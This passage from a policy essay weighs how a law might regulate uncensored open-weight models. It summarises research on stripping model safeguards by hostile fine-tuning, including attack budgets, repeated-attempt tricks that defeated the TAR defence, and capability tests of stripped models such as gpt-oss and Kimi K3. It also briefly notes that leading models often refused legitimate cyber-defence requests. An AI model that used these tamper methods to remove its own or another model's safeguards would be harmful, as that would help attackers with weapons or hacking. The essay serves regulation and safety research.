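A budget for AI models would also have to specify which kinds of attack it covers. Most research has tested only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this focus an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources, without changing the weights.

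The examiner should also ignore attacks that ruin the model, because a criminal would get little useful help from the damaged copy. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped this condition, one attack made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its general-knowledge score from 59 to 18 percent.

### The promise of TAR

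In August 2024, while California's legislature was debating its bill, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard. A program simulates a short fine-tuning attack on it, measures how well the safeguard has held, and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. It does this hundreds of times with varied attacks, each time trying to reduce

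λ₁ × (failure of the safeguard after the attack) + λ₂ × (loss of general ability).

The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set the weight of robustness relative to usefulness. Without the second term, the program could meet its objective by filling the model with noise.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Meta's Llama 3 8B and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, using 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. They assumed that an attacker would not use a significant fraction of the compute it took to train the original model. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions, which experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

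| Version of Llama 3 8B | Biology questions before attack | Average after attacks | Other subjects before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Best earlier method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR kept most of the knowledge inaccessible but lowered scores in other subjects by almost 13 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against one with ordinary refusal training.

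### How the promise failed

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the biology version of TAR using the original code and settings, running each attack five times with random variation between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score.

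Chance matters because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best copy. If an attack works one time in five, an examiner who runs it once has an 80 percent chance of missing the weakness, and one who runs it ten times still has about an 11 percent chance. A legal budget would therefore have to include the number of attempts allowed.

The reported average also made TAR look safer than it was. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged the results of 28 attacks, but 20 were variations of one approach on the same data. Only two were of a kind that TAR's developers had found to break the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25 percent and two restore it to 70. The average is about 28 percent, which looks like guessing, but anyone who picks the right attack gets the knowledge back, so a legal test should use the worst result.

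In an early version of TAR, the weapons-related biology was accessible even without an attack. The model's score rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions and read its full answers. In a later version, further training on text unrelated to weapons largely restored the score. Such text couldn't have taught the model the biology, so TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

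### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first flagged training documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. With the strictest filter, the researchers discarded every flagged document, over 8 percent of the total. With a milder filter, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

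The researchers then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, but the models' scores on the dangerous subjects stayed low. Safeguards added after training, which the researchers tested for comparison, failed under attacks less than a tenth as large. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, so a company could adapt such a model without accidentally undoing the safeguard.

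This result is much better than TAR's, but the models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size. The team that built them also chose and ran the attacks, which is how TAR's developers overrated their method. The test still used multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the public version, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

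The main limit is that a user can supply the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A second safeguard, added after training, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a model trained on the subject might be better at finding and combining the right passages. Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

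### Refusals in the tests of 2026

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether refusals can survive tampering. They tried nine kinds of attack, with 40 variations of each, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness while keeping at least 90 percent of their general score. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93 for harmfulness, so larger models were not obviously more resistant.

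Five of the 21 models had published defences. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two cut the general-knowledge scores of Llama models from around 40 percent to below 10, and the attacks still worked. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, but it scored only 18 percent on general knowledge, compared with about 45 for the original.

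All of these tests measured whether a model would answer, and none of the defences involved filtering the training data. The results are strong evidence against relying on refusals, but they don't show whether the safeguards in models like O'Brien's would be hard to remove.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, looked at how a model changes during an attack. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and multiplied a safety score by a score for general ability. Their overall measure is the area under the resulting curve:

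TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from the first step to the last.

Here t is the number of steps so far, and safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong. A model whose safety lasts for 400 steps therefore scores better than one whose safety fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, because it had lost most of its general ability. A small Microsoft model with no special defence scored highest, at 0.358.

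This measure is useful for comparing defences but would make a poor legal test. A model with a safety score of 0.5 and an ability score of 0.7 gets 0.35 overall, while one with 0.9 for safety and 0.35 for ability gets 0.315. The first model gets the higher overall score even though its lower safety and greater ability both make it more dangerous. A statute should limit danger alone and leave usefulness to the developer, who already has strong reason to care about it.

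### Why a law might require missing knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get it to stop refusing, which takes few examples and no knowledge of biology. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find accurate material, judge which of it matters, and either train the model on it or supply it with each request. That is harder for people with no training in biology, who are also the people the model would help most.

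A legal duty to keep certain knowledge out of open-weight models would therefore be more realistic than a duty to make refusals permanent, which nobody has shown how to do. A duty to exclude knowledge would also be narrower, because it would not affect whether a model writes erotic fiction or criticises a government. Compliance would not depend on how an examiner defines a refusal.

A safeguard of this kind would also leave better evidence when somebody broke it. Someone who collects texts on pathogens and trains them back into a model has done something much more specific than removing its refusals, and a court applying a purpose test like Britain's could infer more about their purpose.

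But filtering works against only some dangers. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, or for very narrow scientific topics. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, because the skills for attacking and defending a network are so closely connected. Writing stories about child abuse requires no specialised knowledge that a filter could remove.

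Filtering also has drawbacks for legitimate users. O'Brien's filters were deliberately overcautious and removed many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher might find a filtered model much less helpful, and fine-tuning it would take the researcher as much work as it would take a criminal. The developer must also decide what to filter before training begins, so a company that learns of a new danger afterwards may have to train the model again.

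### What evaluators cannot yet measure

The definition covers every attack within the budget, but an examiner can only try some of them. Even a standard fine-tuning attack has many settings, and Casper and colleagues write that testing them all would take too much compute. Researchers do not yet know which attacks an examiner must include and which are redundant. Merging a model with another or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards, but few people have tested defences against these changes. A pass would mean that the examiner found no successful attack, which is weaker than what the statute's wording requires.

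Another problem is that researchers usually measure attacks in steps, and the amount of text processed in a step varies. Dahlgren and Muhamed's 500 steps covered at most about 8 million tokens, while 500 steps of O'Brien's attack would cover about 16 million. A statute would do better to set separate limits on tokens, compute and working hours. Pacchiardi and colleagues expected it to be hard to show that such inputs predict how far a model's behaviour will change, yet a developer would have to make that prediction before release.

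Skill is the hardest part of the attacker's budget to define. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the need for expertise is a fragile barrier because companies are building AI agents that can do this kind of engineering. A law written for an attacker who can't program would soon be out of date. It could instead assume an ordinary programmer using the best AI system on sale at the time, but that standard would become stricter every few months without any change in the text.

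Evaluators also can't say how much text to remove. A model may work out dangerous facts from harmless documents, and larger models may be better at this. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

### What resistance costs an attacker

O'Brien's ten-thousand-step attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $68 at $2 an hour per chip. The forum post's figure is about $200. The attacks used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so someone could run all ten thousand steps and still be far below the EU's threshold for becoming a provider. The models withstood attacks of this size, so breaking them would cost more, but nobody knows how much more.

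The cost of any fixed attack also falls over time. The post uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that cheaper hardware cuts the cost of a given result by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that hardware and better methods together cut it by a factor of about 4.2 a year. With these estimates, one can calculate how much an attack must cost today to still cost $10,000 in three years.

| | Cheaper hardware only | Hardware and better methods |
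|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost over three years | 2.7 times | 74 times |
| Cost needed today | about $27,000 | about $740,000 |
| Multiple of a $200 attack | about 140 | about 3,700 |

Larger models may be harder to break. The post describes the possible relationship as

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights and C is the cost for one with N. Starting from $200 for 7 billion weights, a model with 700 billion would cost $20,000 to break if k is 1 and $2 million if k is 2. The post's author knew of no published measurement of k. It could also be less than 1, because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

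There is also a ceiling, because nobody would spend more on breaking a safeguard than on training an equivalent model without one. The cost of training is falling too. The post concludes that safeguards can mainly provide time to develop other defences, such as protection against biological attacks. A budget set in law would need regular increases just to keep the same practical effect.

### Who tests, and what happens after release

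Developers currently rely solely on their own judgement when deciding whether to release a model, without shared standards, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, from OpenAI, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose several tiers of access, with wider release only after a developer has demonstrated safety, and want bodies such as government AI safety institutes to define the thresholds.

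Outside testing matters more here than for most safety rules. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences added after training often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. They find that the best of these defences survive only several hundred steps when others attack them. A company whose release depends on the result would have even less reason to look for a strong attack. Independent testers should be free to design attacks against the particular defence, as Qi and colleagues recommend, and should keep the details of successful attacks secret.

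Testing one model against nine kinds of attack, with 40 variations of each, would take 360 runs. That is manageable for a model with 8 billion weights but expensive for one with a trillion, and a small laboratory might not be able to afford it. A regulator could first screen models for dangerous abilities and reserve the full test for those that have them.

The law would also have to deal with attacks discovered after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. If a developer were liable whenever a new attack succeeded, no careful company could publish a capable model, because nobody can promise that a safeguard will withstand methods that don't exist yet. But a developer whose certificate never expired could go on distributing a model after its safeguards had become worthless.

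Under a workable compromise, the regulator would judge the developer by the attacks known on the day of release and require a margin, for instance by testing the safeguards against ten times the attack budget they are legally required to withstand. When somebody found a cheaper attack, the regulator would add it to the test for later models. The developer would have to stop distributing the affected model, and hosting sites could be ordered to do the same, but copies already on private computers would remain.

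### Whether the duty amounts to a ban

A legal limit on compliance with harmful requests would come close to banning open release. If the maximum score were 0.5, all 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested would fail under the attacks they used. One of those models has only 0.6 billion weights and is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

A limit on dangerous ability would be much narrower, because it would affect only models that could do serious harm. A weak model would pass even if its refusals were easy to remove. Developers of more dangerous models could still filter the training data, keep the weights private, or offer the model as a hosted service until better safeguards exist. Meeting the limit looks demanding but possible for biology. For hacking, the limit might still amount to a ban on the most capable open models, since nobody has shown how to remove the dangerous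 skills and leave the useful ones.

Such a ban would also be incomplete. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, the biosecurity writer Sophie observes that even Meta has kept its most capable recent model closed, while Chinese companies still publish weights. An American or European rule would hardly reach those companies. Sophie would restrict such models only if the US government concluded that they posed an unacceptable risk, and hopes that better safeguards will make restrictions unnecessary.

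Supporters of a duty can reply that a standard doesn't have to be perfect. A safe that resists burglars for 15 minutes still prevents many burglaries. Qi and colleagues similarly note that a defence which fails against a determined attacker may still stop ordinary users from weakening a model by accident. Some people who would spend ten minutes removing a safeguard would not spend several weeks and $10,000 doing it.

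The comparison with safes fails when someone who breaks a model's safeguard publishes the copy, because everyone else then gets it for free, whereas opening one safe doesn't open any others. The budget should therefore reflect what the best-equipped likely publisher could spend, not what an average criminal could. More than a thousand accounts have published stripped models on Hugging Face, and a company like Abliteration could recover a cost of $10,000 from its customers. A cost barrier would work best alongside rules against supplying the broken copies, because the person who paid to break the safeguard would then also risk a penalty for sharing the result.

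## OpenAI's test of what its open model could do without safeguards

A regulator could also assume that someone will strip a model's safeguards, and assess only what the model could do without them. The rule would then apply to any model above a capability threshold, whether or not anyone had modified it. In 2025, OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its gpt-oss models and used the results to help decide whether to publish their weights, which it then did.

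### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) pointed out that these refusal rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

OpenAI's researchers therefore played the part of an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

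OpenAI judged the copies against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had treated one closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. It had judged another closed model, o3, to be below High in both biology and hacking, so the researchers used o3 as a baseline. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

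### What the copies could do

The main biology tests covered the knowledge and laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon, mostly through harmless stand-in questions. OpenAI had scores from human experts for each test.

| Biology test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about the stages of creating a threat | about 20% | above the experts |
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
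| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below the experts |

The modified copy beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and scored lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the copy did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

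The released gpt-oss scored zero on the first test in the table because it refused to answer, but the modified copy outscored the experts. Counting refusals can therefore mislead, since testing only the released version would not have shown how much the model knew about the subject.

OpenAI tested hacking ability with puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the copy trained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. Neither model could complete an attack on any simulated network without help. Removing refusals made no difference because the original had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on a promising approach too soon.

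OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the modified gpt-oss. It published the original model's weights in August 2025. The results are now out of date as a measure of what open models can do, but the method remains relevant to lawmakers.

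### Why nobody has to define "uncensored"

In this method, the examiner makes a copy of the model without its safeguards and measures what the copy can do. A regulator who used it would not need to read the model's label, choose a pass mark for refusals or prove why somebody had modified the model. The developer may publish the weights if the copy falls below the threshold, even though other people will strip them. If the copy reaches the threshold, good refusal training doesn't help, because the test assumes the refusals are gone.

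The method also shows whether a safeguard has reduced a model's ability. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biology before training and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This would not matter under a refusal test, but under a capability test the developer would get credit for filtering only if it lowered the stripped copy's score, as the much stricter filters in O'Brien's experiments did.

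The criterion leaves out much of what people object to in uncensored models. A small model that writes stories about child abuse or helps someone harass a colleague would pass, because neither task takes unusual ability. A company like Abliteration could keep selling a stripped version of any model that had passed. Because refusals don't help a model pass, a law that relied on this test alone would give developers no reason to include them, even though they stop casual users who would never modify a model. Legislators would need another rule to address these harms.

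"High" is also too vague to serve as a legal threshold. Whether help to a novice is "meaningful" is a judgement, and the test scores are only indirect evidence for it. The modified gpt-oss scored above the experts on one test, below them on two, and above or below them on the fourth depending on which expert score OpenAI used. A company can weigh such results together when deciding about its own model, but a statute would have to specify which tests count and how to combine them, or give an agency the power to decide.

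### How hard the examiner tries

Examiners testing a model's capabilities may get less out of it than an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons this might be true of their test. Their training data were limited, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

As in tests of tamper resistance, the number of attempts also affects the result. The researchers estimated this effect with the formula

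share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt and α allows for the fact that a model which has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. (If α is 1, the attempts are independent.) They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical on a private copy of a program but would probably attract attention on a live network.

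Outside reviewers can make it harder for a developer to run a half-hearted test. OpenAI showed its methods to SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. For example, it declined to let the model choose the best of several attempts throughout the tests, because it expected little gain. The reviewers could advise, but OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the training and decided whether to release the model. Under a law, an independent body would need to choose at least the threshold.

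A thorough test is expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An examiner who spent $1 million on a simulated attack would add almost a quarter to that cost. A university often could not afford this, though a large company could.

### A baseline that rises

OpenAI asked both how dangerous gpt-oss could become and how much danger it would add to what people could already download. The second question is reasonable because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is already public. But its answer depends on what other companies have released.

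The baseline for comparison changed even during OpenAI's study. The company first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through. OpenAI concluded that these newer models were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the open frontier. By August the release looked like a small step, but it might have looked like a notable one in June, even though gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

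The researchers fine-tuned only their own model for harm, so they probably underestimated what rival models could do and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss would add.

A legal rule that limited only the danger each release adds would let the total danger grow without limit. Suppose the best open model scores 30 out of 100 on a test of dangerous ability, and the law permits any release that scores no more than five points above the best existing open model. If each new model gains four points, every release is legal, and after ten releases the best open model scores 70. If the law also capped scores at 60, the eighth release, at 62, would be illegal. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

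A fixed limit has the opposite weakness, because once one developer ignores it, everyone else is still forbidden to publish models no more dangerous than the one already in circulation. A regulator could reasonably allow exceptions for such models, but a developer in another country could then set the effective limit for everyone.

### What can change after release

Even an accurate test can go out of date, because somebody may later find a better way to train the model, connect it to better tools or run several copies together. The researchers expected that some of these changes could improve performance.

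A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level it considers dangerous. The size of the margin would be a guess, though, and too large a margin would keep useful models closed. The regulator could also repeat the test every few months on widely used open models. A bad result would come too late to stop the release, but the regulator could use it to warn hospitals and software companies about what attackers can now do, and to decide which later models to examine first.

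### Tests of open models in 2026

Government institutes tested several open models for hacking ability in 2026, but most of their published results are for models as the developers supplied them. In July, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model at hacking a month earlier. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

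Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network might be harder to attack. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

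These results differ greatly from those of August 2025, when neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. The tests differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a threshold that no open model could reach in 2025 might well have applied to one a year later.

The single success also shows how hard it is to base a pass-or-fail judgment on such a test. If Kimi K3 succeeds one time in ten on average, it would still fail all ten attempts in about 35 percent of tests. A law against releasing any model able to complete the attack would have applied to Kimi K3 based on the July result, but the institutes might have seen no successes if they had run the same test the next day.

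Other evaluators have found newer open models in a similar position, ahead of older open models but behind the closed frontier. Irregular, a security testing company, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks but had no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the British institute had found that GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. If that gap is typical, a regulator who sees a closed model cross a threshold has perhaps half a year before an open one does.

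The joint test of Kimi K3 did not include hostile fine-tuning like OpenAI's. Moonshot was still hosting the model, in a way that limited which tests the institutes could run. The model attempted the attacks without fine-tuning, so its refusals probably hid little of its hacking ability, but extra training might have increased that ability. Anthropic's researchers came closer to OpenAI's method by stripping GLM-5.3 of its safeguards, and they found no significant loss of ability. Z.ai had already published the weights, so the result could inform people about the danger but not prevent the release.

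### The dispute over testing open models

Kimi K3's launch set off an argument in the United States about whether to restrict open models at all. On 24 July, Microsoft organised an open letter defending them, and 235 companies and organisations signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

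The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them leaves critical technology in too few hands. Open weights let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. The stripping of GLM-5.3 supports part of this argument, because outsiders needed the weights to study it so closely. But attackers get the weights when researchers do, and can keep using the old copy after researchers find a problem.

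Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Anthropic, 2026). He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. He thought testing should settle such questions, including whether open models pose more risk than closed ones.

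Amodei's critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic would have to take the same tests as developers of open models, but the tests would restrict open models more, even if nobody intended that. If a closed model could help make a weapon, its developer can add filters, check customers and still sell access. A developer who wants to publish the weights can't rely on those measures, and may have to remove the ability or keep the model closed. This disparity is a stronger reason to set the threshold carefully and have an independent body run the tests than to skip them, because developers really do have less control over a model once its weights are public.

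### The American review and its exemption

The US government's voluntary review of advanced AI models began with an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, and it exempted open models in August. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework officials showed companies in early August applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open models made by American companies.

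The exemption may not have lasted. On the day of the meeting, officials told companies that they were considering adding open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level ability. It is unclear whether it has done so. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A coalition from the left and right was calling for its release, and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

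Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued against the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He used Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy saw no sense in testing the next version less thoroughly than Muse Spark 1.1 because of a business decision about how to release it.

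MacCarthy also addressed the objection that testing open models is pointless because a criminal would use a stripped copy that nobody had tested. He replied that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers, and that safeguards shouldn't be left out just because they can be removed. This is a good argument for requiring safeguards, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and block the account, and a pass for the original model would still be little evidence of how a stripped copy behaves. OpenAI's method answers the objection better, because the examiner tests a copy like the one a criminal would use.

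The timing of the American review would be a problem for open models. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Testing that version gives the most accurate result, but a developer who learns a month before launch that its model can provide too much information about pathogens would have to restart training to filter the data. A test during training would be less accurate but would leave time to fix problems.

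### Before and after the weights are public

The strongest practical argument for a capability rule is that there is one identifiable company to regulate before release. That company has the weights, knows how it trained the model and wants permission to publish, which the regulator can withhold. There can also be time for a test, as there was with Kimi K3. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two institutes released their findings on 23 July. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and Moonshot went ahead. A law could require a similar gap between hosting a model and publishing its weights, and make publication depend on the test result.

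After a model is released, a regulator has to rely on other companies. MacCarthy wants to ban dangerous models that fail their tests, and argues that the government could enforce the ban through cloud companies and hosting sites such as Hugging Face. He compares this with gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

How well this would work depends on the size of the model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16, so neither requires a cloud company. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even if someone compressed it as much as OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b, it would need about 20 of those chips. Most people would have to rent them, so a cloud company could check what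 its customers were running. But smaller models are becoming more capable, and Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might eventually reach High.

Foreign developers and cloud companies are harder to regulate. MacCarthy suggests making safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States. This would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate, but only if they want American customers, and a developer shut out of the American market could still publish its weights elsewhere. Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be in China's interest too.

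## Draft definitions tried on seven models

A capability rule applies before release, but people will keep modifying models that are already public. A legislator who wants a rule for those models has to choose among the six criteria or combine them. Applying all six to seven models, most of them real, shows where their results differ.

### The seven models

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, may still refuse some requests because its training text contains refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model from the Olmo family gave harmful answers to 0.2 percent of unsafe requests in one format and 42.4 percent in another that was almost identical. Some developers build refusals into base models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines to help, then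 using them in the earliest stage of training. The base model in this comparison had no such training and has only modest abilities.

R1 1776 is a version of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained in 2025 to answer questions censored in China. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, calls the result "uncensored" and reports that it matched the original in maths and reasoning. The retraining targeted political refusals, not refusals to help with weapons. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared a smaller R1 1776 with several other models and found that the models differed strongly on politics but refused similar topics related to illegal activities.

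OpenAI itself makes a permissive model for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of these defenders had found that leading models often refused their requests. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse fewer hacking requests than its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the new model completed 95.0 percent of a set of advanced requests, while its parent completed 1.5 percent. Switching off the parent's external filters raised its rate only to 2.0 percent, so nearly all the difference comes from the weights. OpenAI keeps those weights on its own computers and gives approved users access after checking their identity.

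Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally remove a model's refusals, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed with commonly used datasets. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues began with models that gave almost no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model gave unsafe answers to 85.7 percent of the requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent in the case they examined. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on school maths problems.

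The same thing happens to published products. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the originals, while UltraMedical was safer. The example in this section is a medical assistant of modest ability that has lost most of its refusals without anyone noticing.

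The remaining three are stripped models:

- A small one, made from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Its page calls it uncensored. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found that the dangerous abilities of stripped Llama 3 models grow with size, so a model with about a billion weights should have few.
- A highly capable one, the stripped GLM-5.3 that anyone could download from Hugging Face in November 2026.
- The same stripped GLM-5.3 behind filters. In this invented case, a company runs the model itself, blocks nearly all dangerous requests and sells the service as an office assistant. (Abliteration's optional filters are similar, but its advertising is not.)

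### One sentence for each criterion

In the drafts below, "dangerous requests" are a regulator's set of requests for help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons.

- Label: the rule covers a model whose supplier describes it as uncensored, unfiltered or free of refusals.
- Behavioural test: the rule covers a model that, as supplied to users, refuses fewer than half of the dangerous requests in either field.
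- Provenance: the rule covers a model that somebody has deliberately modified to make it refuse less.
- Purpose: the rule covers a model that somebody makes, adapts or supplies for use in committing a crime.
- Tamper resistance: the rule covers an open-weight model that an attacker with $10,000 could make comply with half of the dangerous requests.
- Capability: the rule covers a model that, without its safeguards, scores above a set level on a test of hacking or weapons-related science.

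| Model | Label | Behavioural test | Provenance | Purpose | Tamper resistance | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | Usually | No | No | Yes | No |
| R1 1776 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No | Probably | Probably not |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Medical assistant | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
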